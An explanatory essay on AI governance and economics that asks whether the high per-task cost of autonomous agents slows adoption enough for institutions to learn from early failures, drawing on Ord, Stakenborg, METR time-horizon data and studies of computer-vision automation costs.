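# Does the cost of AI agents buy time to learn how to use them safely?

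## The argument that expensive agents give society time

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little or no human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. On some tasks, running an agent costs more than paying a person to do the same work. Some writers on AI safety and governance argue that this expense is useful because it slows the spread of agents, which gives society time to find out how they go wrong and what to do about it.

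Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer pays a clerk $30 to settle a simple claim and an agent that can do the same job costs $90. The insurer has little reason to buy the agent, except perhaps for claims that arrive at night or in a language none of its clerks can read, so it tries the agent on those. After some weeks the agent pays the same claim twice because a customer wrote from two email addresses. An accountant notices, the developer fixes the fault, and the insurance regulator asks other insurers to check for it. Three years later the price has fallen to $10 per claim and every insurer wants an agent, but the fault has already been fixed. If the agent had cost $10 from the start, within a month the whole industry might have been paying claims twice.

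### Agents, tokens and adoption curves

In December 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, still treated the wide deployment of agents as something that may happen over the coming decade. In April 2026, Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) described companies that spend more on AI than on salaries. Software firms were the first to spend this heavily. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes engineers who run several agents at once in the background without supervising them, and power users whose monthly bills exceed $150,000.

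The bills are this large because an agent runs a language model, a program that produces text, at every step of a task. Before release, the developer trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, which takes a vast number of chips. Inference is the computation needed to run the finished model each time somebody uses it. Models process text in tokens, small pieces of about a word or less, and developers charge by the token. A chatbot may run the model only once to answer a question, but an agent runs it again at each step, usually with a growing record of the earlier steps. A task of a few hundred steps can therefore use a great many tokens.

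An adoption curve shows the share of a technology's possible uses that it has reached over time. It is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The adoption window is the time adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of the tasks that will eventually go to agents. Each user has an adoption threshold for each task, which is the price at which an agent becomes worth deploying. A cost barrier exists wherever the agent's full cost exceeds what the user would otherwise pay or gain. If users acted immediately and considered only price, adoption would equal the share of tasks whose threshold is above the current price, so the faster the price fell past these thresholds, the faster adoption would rise.

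### The four links

The insurer's good luck depends on four things, and the general argument needs all of them:

1. Cost keeps most tasks out at first.
2. The barrier falls gradually.
3. Early failures are visible, recoverable and similar to later ones.
4. Institutions correct faster than adoption grows.

Whether cost limits the tasks firms give to agents depends partly on how firms respond to the expense. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months as its use of the coding agent Claude Code grew, and Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. So cost did limit Uber's use, but only after it had overspent. Other employers may knowingly pay the higher price. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, tells firms not to ration AI use, arguing that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not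 from being left behind. A manager who agrees will compare the agent's price with the loss of a market, which is worth far more than a clerk's wages, and will accept a much higher price.

Even if the price falls slowly, people still have to learn something from the early failures. The double payment was an easy case because it showed up in the accounts, the insurer could ask for the money back, and the same fault would have turned up at any other insurer. Many failures are harder to deal with. A customer whose claim an agent wrongly rejects may never complain, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a record leaves nothing to restore. Some failures may occur only once many agents are in use. Hadfield and Koh's open questions include how agents will interact with one another and how they will shape markets, and people will not learn much about either from a handful of agents in a few offices.

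The last step of the argument compares how quickly institutions correct failures with how quickly use grows. Response time runs from a failure until a correction is in force, and includes detection, reporting, diagnosis and the change itself. If use doubles every d months and the response takes r months, use has multiplied by 2^(r/d) when the correction takes effect. With a response time of twelve months and use doubling every year, the faulty agent runs twice as many tasks when the fix arrives as when the fault first appeared. If use doubles every three months, the same response time means it runs sixteen times as many.

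### Who has made the argument

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay from February 2025, and again in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version that the research organisation GovAI published in October 2025. He starts from a change in how developers improve their models. For years they mainly used more computing power for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. With "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, they also began to get better results by increasing inference, the computing a model does to answer each question. Ord reports that ten times more inference on a task can help about as much as three to ten times more pre-training.

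If developers reach human-level performance through pre-training, the finished model may cost much less to run than human labour. They could then deploy it at once, at a profit, and spend the profit on chips to run more copies. The chips that trained the model would also be available to run it, and Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that they could run "millions" of copies. If the same performance instead takes a hundred times more inference, those chips can run only 1% as many copies. Human-level systems may even cost more than the equivalent human labour at first. That would give researchers time to study the systems, and policymakers time to see demonstrations, before the systems transform society.

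Ord admits that "human-level" is imprecise, because AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Ord therefore asks, for each job, whether the first systems that do it better than people will cost more or less than the wages for it. This amounts to asking whether the cost ratio, the agent's cost for a task divided by a person's, starts above one.

The insurer learned by doing, because the harm came to light only when somebody used the agent on real claims, and wider use would have revealed more such harms. Ord is thinking mostly of learning by waiting, which comes with time whatever the scale of use. A safety laboratory needs only a few copies of an expensive system to study it, and a minister can watch a demonstration of one. Learning by waiting depends less on early failures in the field and more on whether laboratories and governments do the work while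 the systems are still expensive.

A year after Ord's first essay, Margot Stakenborg (2026) posted *Agent Economics* on the Effective Altruism Forum. It gives a rough model of the cost of a single task, in which long tasks become disproportionately expensive because agents fail at them and have to try again. Ord commented, and within a day Stakenborg had posted an extended version, which adds that dangerous agents also need computing power and that somebody has to pay for it. Stakenborg concludes in this version that the economics favour short tasks with human checking and "buy meaningful time for safety work".

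Stakenborg writes that the margin collapses if developers solve continual learning, meaning that an agent learns from its work as it goes and stays coherent over a long task as a person does. Stakenborg also sets aside the deliberate misuse of agents. A related idea in AI policy is Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

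### Training, running and fitting in

People who discuss the cost of AI often don't distinguish between different kinds of spending. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", and both Fortune and Landymore repeated the remark in articles about AI costing more than human workers. But Catanzaro leads applied deep learning, a field in which teams train models as well as use them, so his team's compute bill probably includes a good deal of spending unrelated to agents taking over office work.

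The developer pays for training once, no matter how many customers use the model. A high training cost limits how many companies can build a leading model and may delay its arrival, but it does not hold back use after release. It may even speed up that use, since Ord reasons that a developer with more training chips can run more copies on the first day.

The inference cost recurs with every task, and the user pays it directly or through a subscription. Ord's argument depends on this cost. The verification cost, which is the cost of the human time spent checking an agent's work, also recurs, and a user who compares an agent with a clerk has to include it.

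Fitting an agent into an organisation also costs money. In a blog post, *The Real Cost of AI Agents Is Not (just) the Token Bill*, rquickenden (2026) reports spending almost $200 in credits on testing and building a single app, but calls tokens only part of the cost. An agent that updates records and acts across business systems also needs an identity, permissions, security, monitoring and, above all, an accountable owner. This is one practitioner's view, and the sums must vary a great deal between firms. But these costs do not fall just because a developer cuts its token prices, and they can slow adoption by themselves. Some of them, such as monitoring, also pay for the people and systems that would notice a failure.

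### Developers, deployers and regulators

In the insurer's story, an accountant, a developer and a regulator each did something different, and it matters which of them gets the extra time.

Developers learn from their own tests and from customer reports, and they can change a model for every customer at once. But they rarely see a customer's accounts, so they may not learn of a double payment unless somebody reports it. If the best systems are expensive to run, developers and the safety researchers who work with them lose little, because a few copies are enough for many experiments.

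Deployers, the firms and public bodies that use agents, are closest to the consequences. When something goes wrong, they can narrow an agent's permissions or put a person back in the process the same afternoon. They tend not to share what they learn, so a competitor may make the same mistake a month later.

Regulators usually learn last, from reports, complaints and demonstrations, but their rules bind firms that would not have acted by themselves. Regulators also need to see the systems, and Ord points out that developers may keep some of them in-house, using the extra inference during training to improve the next model. As Ord reads the EU's AI Act, it would require oversight of such a model only once the developer placed it on the EU market, so developers would have months to study a system that regulators did not know about.

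### The opposing claim

Opponents argue that agents do not stay expensive for long, and that the price may drop suddenly. They can still accept that expensive agents spread slowly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to another of Ord's essays, calls Ord's framing of inference costs useful but argues that the cost of any given level of capability falls fast.

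OpenAI's price cuts of 30 July 2026 are a recent example of a sudden drop. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 range, by 80% with immediate effect, and the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model for businesses, by 20%. A day earlier the company had disclosed that GPT-5.6 itself had helped to make its infrastructure more efficient, and it said it was passing the savings on. *OpenAI Cuts Prices on Select Models to Make High-Volume Work Economical* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the same cuts. The high-volume work in its title is also where a single fault repeats most often.

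If tokens were the whole cost of an agent, an 80% cut in token prices would take a $100 task to $20, and every task worth between $20 and $100 to automate would become worth automating at once. If tokens made up $60 of the $100 and checking and upkeep the rest, the total would fall only to $52. The premium model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got a faster mode instead of a price cut, so tasks that need the best model stayed about as expensive as before.

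A capability can also become cheaper without a price cut. In distillation, a developer runs a model with a great deal of extra computation and then trains a new model to give the same answers without it. Ord's example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose training alternated these two steps many times. The final program was rated 5,185 when it searched fully through possible moves and 3,055, still professional strength, when it did not search at all. In October 2025, Ord thought it was unclear whether the same process would work for language models. If it does, a capability that was expensive in the laboratory could be cheap when it is first released to the public. Continual learning, the breakthrough that Stakenborg singles out, would have a similar effect, because an agent that needs fewer attempts costs less per finished task even if the price of a token stays the same.

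Any of these would break the gradual fall in price. A regulator that needs a year to respond can keep up with adoption that takes a decade, but if most adoption happens within a few months of a price cut, its first rule will come into force after agents are already in wide use. People would also watch the agents less closely. Stakenborg, who otherwise supports the cost barrier, warns that when another attempt costs almost nothing, a company has reason to let an agent keep trying instead of paying a person to check it. The number of failures would then rise while fewer people were in a position to notice them.

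## What an agent costs per finished task, compared with a person

A price per token does not tell a firm whether an agent is cheaper than an employee. Some tasks take far more tokens than others, the agent sometimes fails and has to start again, and somebody may have to read what it has produced each time. The figure to set against a wage is the cost of a finished task:

cost per success = (computation per attempt + checking per attempt) × expected number of attempts

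If every attempt has the same chance P of succeeding, regardless of earlier results, an agent needs 1/P attempts on average to finish a task. That is two attempts for an agent that succeeds half the time and ten for one that succeeds a tenth of the time.

Stakenborg estimates that an agent takes 80 steps, at $0.22 each, to do what a person does in an hour, so the computation costs $17.60. A skilled employee costs $150 an hour, including overheads. An agent that never failed and never needed checking would therefore cost less than an eighth as much as the employee. These figures are rough, with ranges of $0.02 to $0.55 per step and 50 to 120 steps per hour of human work. But even at the top of both ranges, computation costs $66 per hour of human work, less than half the employee's cost, so any cost barrier in this model has to come from failures and checking.

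### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had people and agents attempt the same set of mostly software tasks and recorded how long the successful people took. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes how METR then plots each agent's success rate against the human time for the task, fits a curve, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take people five hours, though it may well finish its work in twenty minutes.

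The horizon is only one point on the curve, and a cost model needs the rest. Ord's suggestion in 2025 was a constant failure rate, under which an agent is as likely to go wrong in the last minute of a task as in the first. Success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, much as a radioactive substance decays. For a task of length t and a horizon of T,

P = 0.5^(t/T)

The statistician's next step is to let the failure rate change as the task goes on. Gus Hamilton did this in January 2026 by fitting METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

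P = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall scale and κ sets the shape. Choosing λ so that P is one half at the horizon T turns Hamilton's formula into P = 0.5^((t/T)^κ). If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task proceeds.

Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading agents and about 0.37 for people. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that Hamilton was probably right, mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The table applies the formula to three workers, each with a five-hour horizon, and uses Stakenborg's κ of 0.7 for an agent.

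| Task length | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Agent (κ = 0.7) | Person-like (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 92% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 80% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 38% | 44% |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

A low κ therefore reduces the expected number of attempts on tasks much longer than the horizon and increases it on short ones. The choice of formula makes little difference for an eight-hour task, but for a forty-hour task it changes the expected number from 256 to about 20.

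The data don't show which formula is right for very short and very long tasks. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted about as well as the logistic curve METR uses, although the two differ widely at those lengths. Ord notes that the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's.

Zhao proves that METR's curves, and therefore κ, cannot show whether an agent becomes more careful as it works through a task. If half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and the failure rate within each task is constant, the agent fails most of the hard tasks early. The tasks still going after an hour or two are mostly easy, so the failure rate across the group falls even though no single task has become safer. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant failure rates, the fitted κ was 0.53.

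Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same content. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. The 24-step chains were identical to the first half of the 48-step chains. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. The gap was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Both models are small and the task is artificial, but the same steps became harder as part of a longer task. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions.

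The cost formula uses only the average success rate at each task length, so none of this affects it. But it does weaken inferences about how an agent's chances of success change partway through a job, including one that bears on whether firms can cut long tasks into short ones.

### An eight-hour task

An example task takes a person eight hours and costs $1,200 in staff time. One attempt by the agent takes 8 × 80 = 640 steps and costs $140.80. With a five-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, P is 0.5^(8/5), or 33%, so the agent needs 3.03 attempts on average and the computation for a finished task costs $427. With κ at 0.7, P is 38%, the agent needs 2.62 attempts on average, and the computation costs $369. Either way, the agent looks much cheaper than the person, at about a third of the cost.

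These figures leave out the time a person spends checking the agent's work. Stakenborg assumes that checking an attempt takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task. That is 1.6 hours, or $240, for each attempt, including failed ones. The agent is still cheaper than the person, but by less. On Hamilton's model, with 2.62 attempts, checking costs $629 and raises the total to $998, which cuts the saving from $831 to $202. On Ord's model, with 3.03 attempts, the total rises to about $1,154 and the saving falls from $773 to $46.

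The formula also depends on a second attempt being as likely to succeed as the first. METR's data are evidence against this. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's observation that when METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent, so an agent that has failed once has probably been given a task it cannot do.

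In the extreme case, the agent always completes the same 38% of eight-hour tasks and never completes the others. Retrying then wastes money, so the firm does best to let the agent try once, check the result, and give the failures to a person. Each task costs $381 for the attempt and the check, plus a 62% chance of paying a person $1,200, for an average of $1,123. The saving per task falls from $202 to $77.

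Repeated failures on the same tasks make agents less profitable, but they don't change which task lengths are worth trying. If an attempt with its check costs c, a person costs H, and the agent succeeds with probability P, then trying once and falling back on the person costs c + (1 − P)H. That is less than H exactly when P is greater than c/H, and the retry formula gives a cost below H under the same condition.

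Some of the model's other simplifications overstate the agent's cost. An agent that goes wrong early may stop early, so the firm pays for only part of an attempt. A failed attempt may also contain work that a person can finish faster than starting again. Other simplifications understate the agent's cost, above all the assumption that a failed attempt does no harm beyond its own cost. If an agent writes a bad report, the firm loses $141, but if the agent also sends the report to a customer, the firm may lose much more.

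### The floor that checking sets

If computation became free, the only remaining cost of an attempt would be checking it. If a check takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, the agent must still succeed in more than a fifth of its attempts to be cheaper than a person.

With a five-hour horizon, this gives the following limits on the length of task for which an agent is worth using.

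| Costs included | Constant failure rate | κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation only | 15.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Computation and 20% checking | 8.3 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 20% checking, computation free | 11.6 hours | 16.7 hours |

In Hamilton's model, making computation free would raise the length of the longest task an agent can do economically from about ten hours to about seventeen, so a forty-hour task would still be out of range. Stakenborg calculates that for a one-week task, even with free computation, an agent needs a horizon of at least 7.2 hours if checking takes a tenth of the human time, 12 hours if it takes a fifth, and 18.2 hours if it takes three tenths.

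An 80% cut in the price of a step, the same size as OpenAI's cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, would lower the cost of the eight-hour task from $998 to $703. Doubling the horizon to ten hours at the old price would lower it slightly more, to about $689. The difference is much larger for a forty-hour task, which costs about $37,200 with a five-hour horizon. Halving the price of computation reduces that to about $30,300, while doubling the horizon reduces it to $11,900, because the agent then needs six attempts instead of twenty.

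An agent with a five-hour horizon fails far too often on eight-hour tasks for a firm to stop checking its work, whether reliability follows the Weibull curve, the constant-rate formula or METR's own curve. On the Weibull curve with κ at 0.7, the agent succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 42 seconds or less. The constant-rate formula gives a little over four minutes. METR's curve would also give a longer time than the Weibull curve, but nobody has enough data on very short tasks to say which is right.

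The formula also treats the check as perfect, and real checks miss things. Suppose the person who reviews the eight-hour task catches nine failures in ten. Out of 100 attempts about 38 are good, and the reviewer passes those along with 6 of the 62 bad ones. One accepted result in seven is then faulty. A quicker check costs less and lets more faults through, so the verification cost that keeps agents out of some work also helps to decide how many failures anybody notices in the work they do take on. (What cheap computation does to a firm's willingness to check at all is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

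The minimum cost set by human checking almost disappears when a computer can check the work. Tests can check a program, and a formal proof checker can check a proof, without a paid reviewer. Stakenborg suggests that this is why coding agents were the first to succeed commercially.

Firms can also get below the floor by cutting a long task into pieces, although the calculation depends on who checks the pieces. Stakenborg gives two calculations for a future agent with a forty-hour horizon. In one, ten fresh agents each take a sixteen-hour piece of a 160-hour plan, and all ten have to succeed at the first attempt. This happens 2.6% of the time, while a single agent attempting the whole plan succeeds 16% of the time. Stakenborg concludes that dividing the plan is strictly worse, because each new agent starts again in the dangerous early stage of a task. That conclusion holds only if κ describes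 what happens within a single run, and Zhao shows that METR's data cannot establish this.

In the other calculation, a person checks every piece and sends back only the failures. An eighty-hour task costs $11,741 if an agent attempts it whole, but about $5,100 plus the cost of coordination if it is divided into eight ten-hour pieces. This is surely closer to how a sensible manager would do it. A person also checks the work every ten hours instead of every eighty, so a firm that divides tasks to save money gets more supervision too. Research, monitoring and strategy are harder to divide because nobody knows at the start what the pieces are.

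### Are the best agents becoming more expensive?

The $17.60 an hour for computation is an assumption, and attempts to measure the real figure have produced very different answers. The disagreement began with Ord's December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He wrote that everyone had seen METR's graph of growing horizons, but almost nobody was asking what it cost to reach them. If agents manage tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they stay equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster than the length, the record horizons become like Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but aren't practical.

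Ord first asked METR for its spending on each model. METR pointed out that it lets agents run until their performance stops improving, and sometimes long after, so its total spending overstates the cost of reaching that performance. He instead used a chart METR published with its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which shows the horizon each agent reaches as its budget per task rises. He divided each agent's budget by its horizon to get a cost per hour of human work.

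At the budget where each agent was cheapest by this measure, the cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near the limit of what the agents could do. GPT-5's cost rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially, and he expected practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend. He warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI figures from the prices of an older model, o1, and that the true costs might be several times lower.

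A 2026 reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong uses METR's records of individual runs and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares the estimated cost of the tokens with the cost of a person, using only runs in which an agent succeeded on tasks close to its own horizon. For current frontier models, the tokens cost about 3% as much as the person, with no upward trend from one generation to the next.

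Much of the gap comes from the difference between what a user must budget for a task and what the task usually costs. Ord's figure for o3 implies that a user would have to allow about $525 for each task to get the full hour-and-a-half horizon, though most tasks would never use that much. The cap has to be so high because METR calculates a horizon from a curve that runs through tasks of every length. An expensive success on a six-hour task raises the whole curve, which lengthens the horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses one half. The budget must therefore cover the costliest long tasks that raise the horizon, but Ord divides it by the much shorter horizon to get an hourly cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon in that range. According to the reply, Ord's method overstates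 the typical hourly cost by an estimated 9 to 64 times, depending on the model.

The reply acknowledges a bias in its own comparison. Among tasks of the same length, agents are more likely to succeed on the ones that are easy for them, which also use fewer tokens, so counting only successful runs can understate the cost. The reply repeats the comparison for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, where this bias is smaller, and again with failed runs included. Including failed runs raises the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are expensive, but there is still no upward trend across models. The token costs are also estimates, because METR recorded only a total token count for each run and the reply assumes that half the tokens were input and half output.

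The cost barrier depends on how much a firm expects to spend per finished task, and the reply's measure is closer to that than Ord's. But the cost of failed runs must also be included. At the horizon, an agent fails once for every success, so 3% becomes about 6% if failed runs cost the same as successful ones, and more for models that run for a long time before failing. This is still far below the cost of a person. Ord's measure remains useful to someone who wants the best possible performance on an unfamiliar task and cannot tell beforehand whether it will be cheap.

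Epoch AI gives another reason to doubt that the costs Ord found will last. He compared only models that were state of the art at release, so his comparison doesn't show how much cheaper each level of performance becomes afterwards.

The dispute over the cost of computation matters less once a person checks the work. For example, a person costs $750 for a five-hour task, and an agent with a five-hour horizon needs two attempts at it. If checking each attempt costs 20% of the person's price, checking adds $300. The finished task then costs $476 with Stakenborg's figure for computation, or $345 if computation for each attempt costs only 3% of the person's price. A roughly fourfold difference in the cost of computation therefore changes the total by little more than a quarter.

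### Seven months or three

The horizon matters more than the price, so when an agent becomes cheaper than a person on long tasks depends mostly on how quickly horizons grow. Stakenborg starts from a horizon of five hours in February 2026 and assumes it doubles every seven months, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025. But according to the reply to Ord, METR's data for models since 2024 show a doubling about every three months.

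The reply also tests whether that rate depends on high spending. It counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it within a cost cap, and it recalculates the horizons with caps ranging from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost. Some models drop out under the tighter caps. Among those that remain, the doubling time stays between 3.0 and 3.3 months, so increased spending cannot explain much of the progress.

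The two rates lead to very different timelines. In the table, the price of a step stays at $0.22, checking at 20%, and κ at 0.7.

| Time horizon | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 3 months | One-week task (person: $6,000) | Two-week task (person: $12,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | February 2026 | February 2026 | $37,200 | $475,500 |
| 10 hours | September 2026 | May 2026 | $11,900 | $74,300 |
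| 20 hours | April 2027 | August 2026 | $5,900 | $23,700 |
| 40 hours | November 2027 | November 2026 | $3,800 | $11,700 |

METR's horizons for recent models support the three-month column. The seven-month rate averages in the slower years before 2024, and it has not held up as a forecast for 2026. A forecast that puts the forty-hour horizon at the end of 2027 now looks about a year too late. This does not prove that agents reached forty hours in exactly November 2026, because the three-month rate was fitted to earlier models, and confirming a forty-hour horizon requires many tasks that each take a skilled person about a week, which are slow and expensive to collect.

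Stakenborg also considers a higher price of $0.50 a step, expecting more capable models to need more computation at each step. At that price, an agent with a forty-hour horizon completes a one-week task for 93% of what a person costs, but a two-week task still costs 1.4 times as much as a person. The agent becomes cheaper on two-week tasks at an eighty-hour horizon, which it reaches in June 2028 on the seven-month trend or February 2027 on the three-month trend. More than doubling the price therefore delays the point at which agents become cheaper by only one doubling of the horizon, which takes seven months on the old trend and three on the new one.

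Anyone counting on the cost barrier to fall gradually may be wrong. On the three-month trend, the cost of a checked one-week task falls by about 90% between February and November 2026, even if token prices stay the same, because the agent fails less often. A regulator who tracked only token prices would miss this drop.

The calendar is based on METR's tasks, which suit agents better than most office work does. A computer can score all of them, the agent does not have to deal with other agents, and the limits on resources are loose. Each task also comes with a clear definition of success, whereas an engineer or a claims manager often spends much of the day working out what the task is. An agent's horizon on that kind of work may be much shorter than on software, and a person will probably have to check the result.

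## Which tasks and firms the cost holds back

Economists call a task "exposed" to AI if a machine could do it, but not every exposed task is worth automating. Somebody has to pay to set the machine up, and the task may not come up often enough to repay them. The comparison so far has left out setup costs and task frequency. It has covered one task at a time, as if the agent were already connected to the firm's systems and had plenty of work.

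Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, give the example of a small bakery. Its five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that the ingredients haven't gone off. A camera and an image-recognition system could do this instead, but that would save the owner only about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the system would cost.

### Computer vision in 2024

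Svanberg and colleagues made the same calculation for American businesses outside farming. They chose computer vision, software that interprets images, because economists understood its costs better than those of language models. They picked 420 tasks that depend on eyesight, such as inspecting products and reading medical scans, from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated the cost of building a system that accurate. They then compared the cost of the system over five years with the pay it would save for firms of each size and industry.

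Nearly all of the cost is fixed. In a single case study, engineering cost $1,765,000 at the start and maintenance cost $242,840 a year. At the researchers' 5% discount rate, this adds up to almost $2.9 million over five years, excluding data. Running the system costs no more than about 40 cents of computing for each hour of human work it replaces. Whether a system pays for itself therefore depends on how many people at one firm do the same task. On these figures, and counting benefits as well as wages, the bakery would need at least 150 bakers.

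Few firms are that large. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of what American businesses pay their workers, and the tasks that firms would find worthwhile to automate account for only 23% of that, or 0.4% of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

The share of vision work worth automating grows slowly as systems get cheaper, because tasks differ widely in scale. Some wouldn't justify a $1,000 system, while others would justify a $100 million one. The cost therefore has to fall by another multiple to make each further slice of work worth automating. If it fell by half every year, about half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Svanberg and colleagues concluded that automation would displace many workers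 but gradually, leaving room for policy and retraining, much as the cost-barrier argument holds that the cost of agents leaves time to learn to use them safely.

### What general-purpose models changed

The projections assume that each firm pays for its own system. With a general-purpose model, the developer pays for training once and every customer rents the result. Svanberg and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a single system did each task for the whole economy, and found that the share worth automating rose from 23% to 88%.

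They doubted this would happen soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not recognise cancer in an ultrasound image, firms don't like to share their data, and selling one product to thousands of businesses takes a long time. If the market a shared system could reach grew by 5% a year, full automation would take decades. But they noted that language models seem to carry over between settings much better than vision models, and they left open how many language tasks would need no special training.

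A firm that deploys an agent today usually doesn't train a model. It pays for tokens and for fitting the agent into its business. These costs are almost the reverse of those in the 2024 study, where the firm paid millions to build a system and 40 cents an hour to run it. The firm pays nothing to build Stakenborg's agent, but it pays $17.60 in computation for each hour of human work, plus the cost of checking the agent's output.

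The shift from fixed costs to per-task costs affects which firms adopt agents first. A high fixed cost keeps small firms from using agents for any task, while a high cost per task keeps firms of every size from using them for that task. When the price per task falls far enough, a five-person bakery can start on the same day as a supermarket chain. Token prices are therefore less help than fixed costs to a regulator who hoped that a few large companies with lawyers and auditors would make the early mistakes.

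The cost of integration still favours large firms to some extent. Svanberg and colleagues tested a "bare-bones" system with free data and computing, where the firm pays only for a small engineering team, at $165,000 to start and $122,840 a year afterwards. Even then, only 49% of vision work was worth automating. An agent that needs its own engineering team at every firm would face much the same obstacle, but one that a manager can set up in an afternoon would not.

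### Automating part of a task

In the 2024 study a firm either replaces the person on a task or leaves the task alone. Several of the same researchers have since let the firm stop partway. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, write the firm's cost in a form that simplifies to

total cost = (1 − δ × r(a)) × L + κ(a)

Here L is the cost of having people do the whole task, and δ is the fraction of the task the AI could in principle take over. The firm chooses an accuracy a, at which the system does a share r(a) of that fraction and costs κ(a) to build and run.

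A firm pays for more accuracy as long as another dollar spent on the system saves more than a dollar of labour. The saving grows roughly in line with the uncertainty the system removes. The cost rises much faster, because each further gain in accuracy takes more data, more training and a larger model than the one before. A good system can therefore be cheap even when a nearly perfect one is extremely expensive, and many firms do best to buy the good one and have a person do the rest.

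How much labour a system saves depends on the task. Li and colleagues estimate, from curves fitted to their training experiments, that a small system answering a yes-or-no question about an image saves 80% of the labour and a larger one saves 91%. When the system has to choose between 500 categories, the estimates fall to 35% for the small system and 75% for the larger one.

They then repeated the calculation for the American economy. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones.

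| Who shares one system | Svanberg and colleagues: share of vision pay worth automating | Li and colleagues: share of vision pay worth automating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the firm | 23% | 10.8% |
| All firms in an industry group | not given as a figure | 96.7% |
| The whole economy | 88% | 99.6% |

The two columns measure slightly different things, because Li and colleagues count only the part of each task that the system takes over. But sharing a system makes a large difference in both. For a firm on its own, partial automation accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points, and full automation for the other 2.4. When the whole economy shares a system, full automation accounts for 95.8% of vision pay.

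In this model, partial automation keeps a person involved to finish the work, but that person may have little left to do. Among the partly automated tasks at the industry level, the system does 93.4% of the vision work on average. In Li and colleagues' radiology example, the system might sort scans into normal and abnormal, and the radiologist would then examine the abnormal ones more closely. If the system has labeled a diseased scan as normal, the radiologist may never look at it.

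### A cutoff for each task

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, November 2026) bases its model on the cost of each task instead of the cost of building a system. The two margins are the jobs that AI removes from existing businesses and the jobs that new businesses create. Only the first part of the model, in which a firm chooses between a person and AI, matters here.

A task takes a person one hour, at a wage of w. With AI it takes k/γ units of computation, at a price of p per unit, plus v hours of a person's time for review and correction. The number k is larger for tasks that need more computation, including retries, and γ is the efficiency of the AI. The firm uses AI when

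p × k/γ + w × v < w

Rearranging gives the largest k for which AI is worth using:

k* = γ(1 − v)w/p

The firm subtracts the cost of the review from the hour's wage and calculates how much computation the remainder will buy. It gives AI any task that needs less computation than that.

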